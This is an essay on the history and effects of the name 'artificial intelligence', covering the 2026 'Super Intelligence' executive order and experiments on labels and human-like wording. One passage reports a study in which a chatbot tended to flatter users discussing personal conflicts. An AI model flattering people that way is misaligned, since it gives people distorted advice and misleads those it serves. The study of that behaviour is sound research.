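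### Praise and protest

Calling a program intelligent both describes and compliments it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, therefore classify "AI" as a thick concept, as Cave did with "intelligence". They argue that what the term describes is unstable, because people use it for methods, products, whole industries and machines that do not exist, but that its power to confer prestige is stable. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly suggests that researchers' choice of words affects how the public reacts. "Statistics" excites people least, "machine learning" excites them more, and "artificial intelligence" may cause a media frenzy.

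Because "AI" refers to many kinds of program, people can credit one kind with the benefits of another. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a 2026 interview in which Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the world would burn much more fossil fuel over the next four or five years, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". According to Luccioni and LaCroix, the programs most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive models, whereas LLMs account for the rush to build data centres. Calling both "AI" makes the benefits of the small models sound like a reason to build the large ones.

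Luccioni and LaCroix's most original claim is that opponents strengthen the word too. Graffiti in Montreal attacks "AI" with no mention of which kind. Protest posters show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. They argue that protesters who treat all of this as one enemy confirm the companies' picture of AI as a single, increasingly independent force. Warnings of catastrophe have the same effect, in their view, because a technology that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful and therefore valuable.

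Suchman (2023), in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, asks how people came to take for granted that AI is a thing, even as they argue about it. In a passage that Downes quotes, Suchman attributes this to "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters". *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 texts about AI, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Enthusiasts wrote thirteen, people who feared disaster wrote ten, and critics or writers who presented several views wrote the rest. The texts often compared human and artificial intelligence directly and described AI as acting by itself, which hides the people who build it. The sample consists of influential texts, so it shows what prominent commentators wrote but not how common these habits are.

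Protest plausibly helps keep "AI" in circulation as the name of one thing. It is much less clear whether protest also benefits the companies, and Luccioni and LaCroix offer examples but no measurement. Some of their examples suggest the opposite, such as the temporary halts on data centre construction by several cities and the state of New York. Opponents can win such halts by talking about land, water and electricity, without any theory of what AI is. And many of the people who warn of catastrophe are academics with nothing to sell.

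The expert systems bust is a clearer counterexample to the claim that praise, protest and fear all strengthen a word. Criticism of AI after the bust did not strengthen the label, and people used it less for years. The difference may be that critics in the 1990s thought AI didn't work, whereas many of today's critics fear that it works too well. If so, people use a word less when they stop believing in the thing it names, but not necessarily when they are angry about it.

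The term "AI" may also be losing its flattering sense. Luccioni and LaCroix mention a 2026 study in which 99% of the visual artists polled disliked AI. To them, "AI" hardly sounds like praise, though "intelligent" presumably still does. Most people now say only the initials, which may make it easier to dislike AI without seeming to dislike intelligence.

### What the audience brought

Stories about thinking machines gave the public an idea of AI long before there were any products. The best evidence that fiction helped the name stick is that Hamilton's magazine story used the phrase before the Dartmouth proposal, and Steven Spielberg used it in the title of his 2001 film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, when many researchers still avoided it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) adds that decades of such stories have reinforced the habit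 of treating AI systems as nearly human.

But cybernetics had its own science fiction. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists works such as Raymond F. Jones's *The Cybernetic Brains*, first published in a magazine in 1950. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, links with science fiction and the counterculture damaged the subject's standing among scholars. Fiction was also a liability in nanotechnology. Eric Drexler had popularised the subject in the 1980s by describing machines that would build things molecule by molecule. After the funding arrived in 2000, established scientists dismissed his vision as science fiction to keep it out of the field.

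Fiction also offered other words. A 1954 anthology was called *Science Fiction Thinking Machines*, and "robot" was more familiar than either "thinking machine" or "artificial intelligence". Novels and films therefore explain why people so quickly understood the idea of a machine with a mind, but they do much less to explain why "artificial intelligence" became the usual name for it.

People also readily see minds where there may be none. In a classic experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short animation of triangles and a circle, and the viewers described a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Freire and colleagues review an evolutionary explanation for this. Seeing too many minds is the safer error, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does very little harm, while failing to notice a real predator can be fatal.

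Language is a particularly strong cue. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and applied a matching rule. For example, a rule could take "unhappy" from "I am unhappy" and put it into a question about how long the person had been unhappy. ELIZA had no information about unhappiness, but some users confided in it. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. The tendency to credit a program with more understanding than its workings justify became known as the ELIZA effect.

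Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression that an LLM has a mind. Pareidolia is seeing a face in a cloud or an electrical socket. Coherent, responsive text can likewise suggest a mind, even to someone who knows that it comes from a computer. Freire and colleagues cite the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that this impression soon disappears with ELIZA but survives long conversations with an LLM. Freire and colleagues reply that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even consistency wouldn't prove that a program understands. Their reply doesn't affect the explanation of why people say "AI", because a mistaken impression can spread a word as well as a correct one.

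Conversation explains much about the period after 2022, but it can't alone explain the name's success, because ELIZA had the same effect on people in the 1960s and no boom followed. The label's popularity among companies also began with programs that recognised images and played go, several years before most people had a long conversation with a computer.

### Programs that did the work

Perhaps the name caught on because it finally fit the programs, or nearly did. LLMs meet many of the goals in the Dartmouth proposal. ELIZA's users could judge it only by their impression of being understood, but someone who asks an LLM for a program can run it and see whether it works. This is the simplest explanation for why so many people accepted the name after 2022, and critics who focus on marketing tend to underrate it.

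Earlier programs, however, often lost the AI label when they succeeded. Later theorem provers were far better than Newell and Simon's original, but their makers did not brand them as AI, according to Communications of the ACM. Chess programs on a phone can now beat grandmasters, and people have concluded that chess doesn't require intelligence. Similar methods did not always get the same label either. In 1968 researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published A*, a method of finding the shortest route, for a robot called Shakey, and the method became a famous piece of AI. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had already published a closely related method, but nobody called it AI because he did not work in that field.

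LLMs probably kept the name because they do so many different things. When a program can only play chess, people can decide that chess was never a good test of intelligence. That is harder to say about conversation, programming, translation and mathematics all at once. LLMs were also marketed far more heavily than chess programs, and it would be difficult to separate the two effects.

Better programs gave people more reason to use the word "intelligence", but they didn't settle what it means, either. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that people largely agreed about what the model had done but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence.

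### Different explanations for different periods

Most of these reasons explain little about 1955, when there were no AI laboratories to protect, no program could hold a conversation, and the immediate audience was a handful of researchers and two foundation officers. McCarthy mainly wanted to state the goal. The high standing of intelligence mattered because it made the goal ambitious, which is also why Shannon had been wary of the phrase. It helped a little that the name was flexible enough to cover both neuron nets and theories of computation in the same proposal. Fiction may have made the phrase easier to think of, but there is no evidence that it influenced McCarthy.

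Lock-in and the flexibility of an umbrella term best explain the name's survival until about 2012, and they depend on each other. "Cybernetics" was flexible but had few American departments to preserve it. "Expert systems" had company groups and large budgets, but the name was too narrow to cover what came next. "Artificial intelligence" had professors, journals and textbooks, and could also take in new methods when old ones failed. The programs' performance explains little, because the name survived two periods when they disappointed people.

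The word's flattering sense and double meanings best explain why companies switched from "big data" and "machine learning" to "AI" in the 2010s. They could choose any name, and they chose the most flattering. The public accepted the name after 2022 because of how the systems conversed and performed. Marketing still amplified the word, but the word had been available for years without persuading most people that they were dealing with an intelligence.

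The word's later success also depended on universities having kept it through the bad years. OpenAI then adopted the name and applied it to its products. If the universities had dropped it in the 1990s, ChatGPT would still have astonished people in 2022, but they might well have called it something else.

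## What happened when a government ordered a new name?

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence". John McCarthy, who proposed the older name in 1955, could only hope that other researchers would use it. In its first two months the order changed much of the government's own writing, but elsewhere it changed little beyond the vocabulary of a few executives.

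### From a complaint to an order

In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces Trump's dislike of the old name to July 2025, when he launched his administration's AI Action Plan and said he couldn't stand "the name artificial anything", because the technology was "pure genius". That December he suggested "supreme intelligence" while signing an order against state AI laws. On 19 September 2026 he opened an online poll that offered "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence.

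He then picked a name that was not in the poll. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would use "super" instead of "artificial", and that he hoped the world's would too. "Let's see if I have any power," he added. A State Department official instructed American diplomats to make the change in their documents and remarks, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the new name at the UN the next day.

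After the speech, Trump held another vote, between "super" and "superior". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and that the order cites no other consultation. The voters were people who follow Trump online, they could not choose to keep "artificial", and he had already announced the winner to the UN. A YouGov poll taken in the week of the order did include the old name, and 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, while 9% preferred "super intelligence" (Lawler, 2026, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*).

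(Trump ran his polls on Truth Social, the platform he owns. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026), a summary of another outlet's article, places the first one on X. Hendrix quotes its wording from Truth Social, and Stanciuc and Lawler also name that site.)

### The reasons and the rules

Trump wanted a new name because, he said, "artificial" was "a fake word" and made the technology sound like a hoax. Herbert Simon had disliked the word for nearly the same reason but decided to put up with it.

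The order gives a different reason. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes its claim that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the old term came into use, and "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". The historical part of this claim is doubtful, because the Dartmouth proposal already covered every feature of intelligence, as well as machines that improve themselves.

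The new name also had a political motive. Lawler reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash against AI and data centres, and hoped a new label would remind people of the technology's promise but not its bad reputation. Jensen Huang, then still head of Nvidia, had begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories".

According to the law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, the new name applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old name. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the order applies.

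Officials will find that last rule hard to follow, because the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of Title 15 calls "artificial intelligence". Anyone explaining what the new term covers has to mention the old one. Banners on the National Institutes of Health website now warn visitors that they may see both terms.

The borrowed legal definition is also too broad for the order's reasoning. The argument for the new name is about the most advanced systems, but the definition covers almost any program that makes predictions. If the tax authorities use a simple statistical model to guess which returns contain errors, the name Super Intelligence now officially applies to that model too.

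Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to send the president proposed legislation with a new definition and advise whether the existing statutes should change. It is unclear whether he met the deadline. The draft was to go to Trump, not the public, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean Kratsios was late. On 6 December Giella still gave the borrowed definition as the one in force. Even a finished draft would have no legal effect until Congress passed it.

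### What the agencies did

The White House took about a month to change its main pages. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a running log of official statements and web pages, records that on 2 October, the day the order appeared in the Federal Register, AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". The White House menu included "Lead the World in AI". By 29 October, AI.gov was titled "SI.gov" and no longer used "AI" anywhere. The menu had changed to "Lead the World in SI", although one link still read "AI.Gov". The order sets no date for the switch, so the delay did not violate it.

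New documents adopted the new name faster, and sometimes applied it to earlier policies. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued with the order, already used it. According to Inside the Suits, the fact sheet mentions a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026, six months before the order, and the previous administration's "SI policies". The fact sheet kept the original name of "America's AI Action Plan".

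Other agencies varied. The examples from the State and Energy departments below come from Giella and the rest from Newsroom America.

| Agency | Publication | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement | Request for surveillance systems in detention facilities | "SI-powered" |
| Pentagon | Announcement of Project Meridian, a day after the order | The old term |
| Federal Trade Commission | Press release | "Superintelligence", as one word |
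| Health and Human Services | Press releases up to early November | No sign of the new term |
| State Department | Web page on Pax Silica, an agreement on AI supply chains | "Super Intelligence" once near the top, then "AI" four times |
| Energy Department | Announcement of research awards | "Super Intelligence", but half of the 12 projects listed have "AI" in their names |

One project on the Energy Department's list is AXIS, short for "AI-extended Interfacial Separations". Replacing "AI" with "SI" creates a practical difficulty because the acronym no longer spells a word.

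Giella judges that officials have mostly complied. These examples fit that judgment, but nobody has measured compliance. Reporters chose the pages because they were striking, and they are more likely to report a lapse than a routine replacement. Finding out what share of federal writing has changed would require counting the terms in a random sample of new documents from each agency. Officials' speech is even harder to judge. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said "AI" in an interview on 3 October. On 13 November, with every flight in the country grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied. Hendrix thought Mullin almost seemed to be joking.

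### Companies and the press

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the day of the order. Some of the executives who appeared with Trump still said "AI". Elon Musk of xAI caught himself and switched to "SI". Huang slipped once, corrected himself and said, "I am going to get good at this."

Company representatives spoke more frankly when Lawler did not name them. Some said their companies supported the change and would use "SI" in meetings with the president and work for the federal government. Others did not expect it to catch on anywhere else. One source compared it to Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico, the "Gulf of America", which many oil executives adopted.

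Calls with investors are a better test of what companies call their products, because the president is not the main audience. In the calls for the third quarter, only Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the new term consistently, while executives at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet said "AI", according to a CNBC analysis cited by Newsroom America. Zuckerberg's usage is weak evidence that the order influenced him, since Meta had named a laboratory after superintelligence the year before. Musk is a clearer case, though he too still mixes the terms. He promised to rename his company's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, and three days after the order he wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", meaning "formerly known as AI".

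News organisations mostly ignored the new name, including several that Trump might have expected to help. On 27 October he complained that *The Wall Street Journal* was not using it, and promised that the government would soon ban the old term in "all relevant documents". The conservative channel Newsmax did not use the new name either. A month later he criticised the Fox News host Shannon Bream for repeatedly saying "artificial intelligence". Fox hosts vowed to defy him, according to *Trump Demands 'Super Intelligence' Mandate* (Charles, 2026). Hostility to Trump can't be the whole reason, since these outlets have conservative audiences. A host who says "SI" also has to explain it to viewers, who already know what "AI" means.

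Trump also claimed that Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would make the term mandatory. EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) points out that the SEC oversees financial markets, not broadcasters, and that the order does not apply to private news organisations. An SEC rule could matter more for companies, which file their annual reports with the agency. So far, Trump's claim is the only evidence that such a rule is coming.

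The same article covers the best-known figure on public usage, the CNN analyst Harry Enten's finding that over the previous month Google searches for "artificial intelligence" had outnumbered those for "super intelligence" in all 50 states. The result is unsurprising, and the measure is rather crude. It treats a state where the old term led by 51 to 49 the same as one where it led by 99 to 1, and it leaves out everyone who typed only "AI". People who searched for "super intelligence" may also have been looking up news about the order. A monthly count that included the initials would be more useful, although "SI" has so many other meanings that the results would be hard to interpret.

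### California and Congress

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed his own order on 30 September, one day after Trump's. Under Executive Order N-10-26, state agencies keep writing "artificial intelligence", whatever name the federal government prefers. The order keeps California's documents consistent with its own laws. It also let Newsom, a Democrat, oppose Trump while risking almost nothing, and his speed in signing it suggests that he saw this advantage.

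Congress matters more, because it wrote the definition that Trump's order depends on. On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence in general. He made an exception for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". One member can't guarantee what Congress will do, but unless it acts, the statutes will still use the term "artificial intelligence", whatever the agencies write.

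That leaves organisations with two official vocabularies. Dickey sees this as the order's main practical effect in *AI by any other name?*, which is written for people who manage privacy and AI rules inside companies. Suppose a firm sells scheduling software to a federal agency. The agency's guidance may refer to SI while the firm's contract, its internal policies and the law of its home state refer to AI. Under the order, the terms cover the same systems, but the firm's lawyers can't assume that they match everywhere, particularly if Congress later adopts a new definition. Wiley adds that federal language may diverge from international industry standards.

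### How this differs from 1955

McCarthy had no power over the people he wanted to persuade, and some of them ignored the name for years. Trump can direct the executive branch, which is large and publishes a great deal. Old names persist because nobody wants to switch alone, and an order can partly solve that problem by making the agencies switch together. But the agencies exchange documents every day with states, courts, companies and foreign governments that have not switched, so they still have the difficulty of using a different name from the people they work with.

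People who took up the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s and 1960s got a clearly stated goal and, later, colleagues, journals and money. The new name doesn't help its users make any new distinction, because by definition it covers exactly the same systems, but using it may win them the president's goodwill. Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, calls the term a "litmus test of fealty" and argues that the big technology companies have little choice but to use it, since the president's displeasure could hurt their business and their shareholders.

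Trump did much to make the term a political test. On 8 October he wrote that anyone who says "artificial intelligence" is "THE ENEMY". Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026) notes that his own White House was still using the term at the time. The administration had already punished the Associated Press over a name, barring it from some White House press events after it did not adopt "Gulf of America". McCarthy also had a personal motive for choosing the name, since he wanted to avoid Norbert Wiener, but in 1956 nobody could have guessed a researcher's politics from the words "artificial intelligence".

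A loyalty test can spread a word quickly among people who need the president's favour. It probably also limits the word's spread, because it gives his opponents a reason to avoid the word and makes neutral speakers wary of seeming to take sides. Even Trump has not always treated the new name as an ordinary one. In an interview that CBS broadcast on 8 November, he told an interviewer who said "AI" throughout that China's president was "all in to SI, as I call it".

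The new name also had an existing meaning. By 2026 researchers had used "superintelligence" for almost thirty years to mean a mind far beyond any human's. "Artificial intelligence" had appeared in print now and then before 1955, but no group of researchers was using it for something else. "Superintelligence" was also at the centre of a political argument. The week Lieu spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban it. Under the order's definition, such a ban would cover the model that checks tax returns. The initials "SI" were already the standard abbreviation for the International System of Units, the modern metric system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes the American guide to those units, is now updating its communications to use "SI" in its new sense.

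Unlike "Gulf of America", Trump's new name for the Gulf of Mexico, "Super Intelligence" describes the thing it names. "Gulf of America" is an odd name to many people, but it only identifies a body of water, without describing it in a way that could be false. Someone who calls a spam filter "Super Intelligence" seems to be making a claim about the filter. Sammons (2026) makes a similar objection in *No, It's Not "Super Intelligence"*, an article in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, arguing that Trump's renamings are usually fairly harmless but that this one could have "wide-ranging and harmful consequences".

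### Too early to call

Polls and searches from this autumn show that the public has not adopted "Super Intelligence" after two months, but they can't show whether it eventually will. "Artificial intelligence" took much longer than that to catch on. In the autumn of 1956, almost no one outside a small circle used the term, and Newell and Simon took more than a decade to accept it.

The new name could still catch on through institutions, as "nanotechnology" did after 2000. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A Super Intelligence Task Force has since issued compliance guidance for companies. If agencies create SI grants, job titles and offices, the people who hold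 them will have a reason to keep the name. But a later president could revoke the order with a signature. The years after Trump leaves office will be a much better test, because people will be free to drop the term without offending him.

The order replaced "artificial" with "super" but kept "intelligence". Litt (2026), in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, argues that people already emphasize intelligence far too much and artifice far too little when they talk about AI. By that standard, Trump removed the more useful word. He seems never to have considered removing "intelligence". "Superior", "Extreme", "Supreme" and "Super" were all candidates to go in front of it, and neither poll included a name without it.

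## Does the name change what people believe?

The people who promoted "Super Intelligence" hoped a new name would improve the technology's reputation. Critics of the term "artificial intelligence" worry that it already makes people expect too much. Both assume that names change beliefs. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to see different names.

Studies of this often merge two questions. One is whether people judge a system differently when someone calls it "AI" instead of a term like "an algorithm". The other is whether human-like language affects their judgment, for example whether they trust a program more when a text says it "thinks" than when it says it "computes". The label and the human-like verbs can appear separately, as in "the AI calculates a price" and "the program decides", so the two questions could well have different answers.

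### Human-like wording

The most thorough recent test, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), concerns wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues made two versions, with the same content, of published articles about LLMs and about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. In the first version, nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do". In the second, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were "smart engines" in the first and "complex sets of algorithms" in the second.

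Before and after reading seven or eight pages, each participant answered questions about who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers such as doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared how much the two groups' answers changed. For example, if agreement with a statement rose from 3.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale among readers of the human-like version, and from 3.1 to 3.4 among readers of the plain one, the estimated effect of the wording would be 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1 points.

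Hou and colleagues recruited 900 Americans between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. They reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the results are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has one of a plausible size. An ordinary significance test can't provide this kind of evidence that there is no effect.

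With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was mostly moderate in strength. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will match human teachers. For the articles about LLMs alone, there was weak evidence that the wording affected answers to that question, but one weak result among 13 could easily be chance.

To check whether a study of about 40 minutes could change people's minds at all, the researchers had 97 of the 815 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI instead. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, but that result is less convincing because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. Even these articles did not shift opinions about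 whether AI will replace human work. Those opinions may be hard to move, so the lack of an effect from wording on that measure is less informative.

The researchers also asked participants to describe a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, to test whether they picked up human-like language themselves. The wording of the LLM articles made no difference, with a Bayes factor of about 18 for no effect, but readers of the frightening articles used more human-like language afterwards. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but the Bayes factor they report, 2.671, is smaller than one of 2.893 that they call weak. A misplaced comma could explain this.

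Two years earlier, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, had found much the same about trust. The team included Emily Bender, a linguist who regards "AI" as a marketing term, so it had no obvious reason to want a null result. They invented 16 products, wrote a human-like and a plain description of each, and showed 954 people pairs of products, one with its human-like description and the other with its plain one. About two thirds of the participants chose which product in each pair they would trust more for their own use. They chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a 51% to 49% split that is well within what chance would produce. The split was almost the same when the team asked which product would give its users better output.

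Descriptions in which the product knew, believed or decided things seemed to do better at first, as participants preferred them in the first of the team's two studies. In the second study, the team used that kind of wording for different products. The table shows how often participants chose the human-like description when asked about their own use.

| Products | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
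| Recommendation systems and personal assistants | Knowing and deciding: 56.5% | Acting independently: 55.0% |
| Tutors and shopping assistants | Asking and telling: 51.6% | Knowing and deciding: 49.8% |

In the second study, people still preferred the same products when the wording was moved to others, so something about recommendation systems and personal assistants probably made human-like descriptions appealing. The first study alone would have suggested that words about thinking increase trust.

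Several participants said they distrusted both products and chose the one they distrusted less. This is a weakness of forced choice, which can show which of two descriptions people prefer but not whether human-like language makes them trust such products more in general. Hou and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each person about one technology, and they also found little effect. They cite a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy with a similar overall result. None of these studies exactly repeats another, but together they make a large immediate effect of human-like wording unlikely.

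Telling people outright what LLMs are can have more effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed Americans without special knowledge of computing a video of up to five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, as tools or as companions. A fourth group watched no video. All 470 participants then rated the extent to which LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos changed other attitudes, such as trust, but did not reduce the ratings.

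The finding held when the team repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people. This time participants also looked up facts using an LLM's answers, and those who had seen the machine video relied less on answers that contradicted themselves. But the companion video made a claim about what LLMs are and supported it with an explanation. The experiments therefore show that people can be persuaded in five minutes that an LLM has more of a mind, but they do not show that a verb alone could persuade them.

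### The label itself

The closest test of the label came before ChatGPT. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues gave each of 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten terms, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program", "machine learning" and "sophisticated statistical model". Participants rated the term on six properties without being given a description of a system.

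Participants rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than most of the other terms. They also rated it as more competent than "algorithm", "automated system" or "machine learning". But "computer" and "computer program" also scored high on competence, so a term could sound capable without the word "intelligence".

Some of the effects were large. The term used accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the systems seemed, 18% in how competent, 14% in how human-like and 11% in how complex. These figures cover all ten terms, though, and some of the differences are unsurprising, since most people would find a computer more familiar than a sophisticated statistical model. With about 40 people per term, the comparisons between particular terms are also rather imprecise.

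The differences disappeared when the same participants compared the systems with people. They rated how well the system, described by whichever term they had been given, would do at 13 tasks, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better than a human). No other term differed from "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points, and no difference was statistically significant. The task mattered more, with ratings for predicting the weather, the highest, over 1.8 points above those for diagnosing mental illness, the lowest. Langer and colleagues suggest that asking for a comparison with humans may have led people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

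In a second experiment, 622 people read about a decision affecting an employee called Chris. The decision-maker either assigned him a machine part to check or evaluated his work by analysing his phone calls with customers. Within each version, only the name of the decision-maker varied, and it was either "a manager" or one of six terms for a system. Participants thought decisions by "artificial intelligence" less fair than those by an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model", and trusted them less. So the label that had made a system sound more competent than an algorithm also made people trust it less when it had power over someone. But participants' answers to a longer questionnaire about the fairness of the procedure did not differ between the terms.

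Langer and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Lee, who had found no significant difference in how much people trusted an algorithm and a human manager to assign work. They got the same result when they used the terms "computer program" or "robot", but not when they used "artificial intelligence" or "algorithm". They warn that the choice of term can decide whether a study replicates. That is a fair warning, but it can't fully explain this case, because Lee had also used the word "algorithm".

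Marketing researchers later found that the label can put customers off. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues (2024) tested product and service descriptions on more than 1,000 American adults. The university's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* gives the example of a smart television. Two groups read the same description of it, except that only one version included the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term were less willing to buy. Cicek's explanation is that the term lowers emotional trust. The effect was stronger for products that seemed risky.

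Cicek's co-author Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that purchase intentions fell whenever the researchers mentioned "AI" rather than "high tech". If "high tech" was the comparison, that term may have made the products more attractive, while "AI" had no effect of its own. Testing a third description with neither term would separate the two effects. The experiments also measured what people said they would buy, which isn't always what they buy. Still, the finding fits Langer's result on trust, and it suggests that companies may have overestimated how much the label appeals to their customers.

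More recent studies have tested labels that tell people when AI is involved. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. They saw either no label, a basic notice that it was AI, or one of two stronger warnings. The basic notice had no measurable effect on people's perceptions, with every difference below 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Participants presumably already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned little from the notice.

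The stronger warnings, about flattery and its effects, lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. At 0.18, the average person who saw the warning trusted the chatbot's morals about as much as someone at the 43rd percentile of those who saw no label. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. Labels on what AI produces also have limited effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 3,861 people, labelling a news article as AI-made lowered its perceived accuracy but not support for the policy it described. However, that experiment did not test whether calling AI by a different name changes what people believe.

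None of these experiments isolates the word "intelligence". "Artificial intelligence" and "algorithm" have no words in common, and people have heard different things about each. Hou and colleagues replaced "smart", which is close in meaning to "intelligent", but they also changed many other phrases and left "AI" in both versions. A better test would compare "machine intelligence", the old Edinburgh name, with "machine learning" in otherwise identical descriptions, although more people would recognise "machine learning". Comparing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" would test only the adjective.

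It also seems that nobody has repeated Langer's ten-term experiment since ChatGPT appeared, and the label may well have different effects now. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29% of adults named chatbots as the technology that first comes to mind when they think of AI, and only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction.

### A tool, a brain or a search engine

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) studied what people think AI is by asking about 1,000 Americans a month to complete the sentence "AI is like". They collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). About 1% of people compared AI to a god and 0.5% to a thief.

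The team measured how human-like each comparison was by using a language model to calculate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it". For "AI is a teacher", the model rates "He is a teacher" as more probable than "It is a teacher", so the comparison counts as human-like. For "AI is a library", "it" fits much better. The team also scored each answer for warmth and competence by how close its meaning was to lists of words associated with those qualities.

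The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% over the period, and the warmth score by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. More people mentioned teachers, friends and assistants, and fewer mentioned computers or search engines. (The figure for warmth sounds more dramatic than it may be. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and an increase from 0.100 to 0.141 would also be 41%.)

The question used the name "AI" throughout, so the name alone can't explain why the answers changed. People also came to see AI as less competent, the opposite of what one would expect if repeatedly hearing "intelligence" made them think more highly of the programs' abilities. Over the same months, millions of people tried chatbots that replied politely and sometimes made things up, which could explain why AI came to seem warmer but less competent. Cheng and colleagues caution that their data can't establish what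 caused the change.

### Do people think AI is smarter than they are?

In January 2025, Elon University surveyed 500 American adults who used LLMs. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025) reports that 49% thought the LLMs they used were smarter than themselves, including 26% who said "a lot smarter". Another 18% said the LLMs were about as smart, 20% said they were less smart, and 14% did not know. The margin of error was about five percentage points. In the same survey, 69% said the LLM they used most acted as if it could think and reason at least a small amount of the time.

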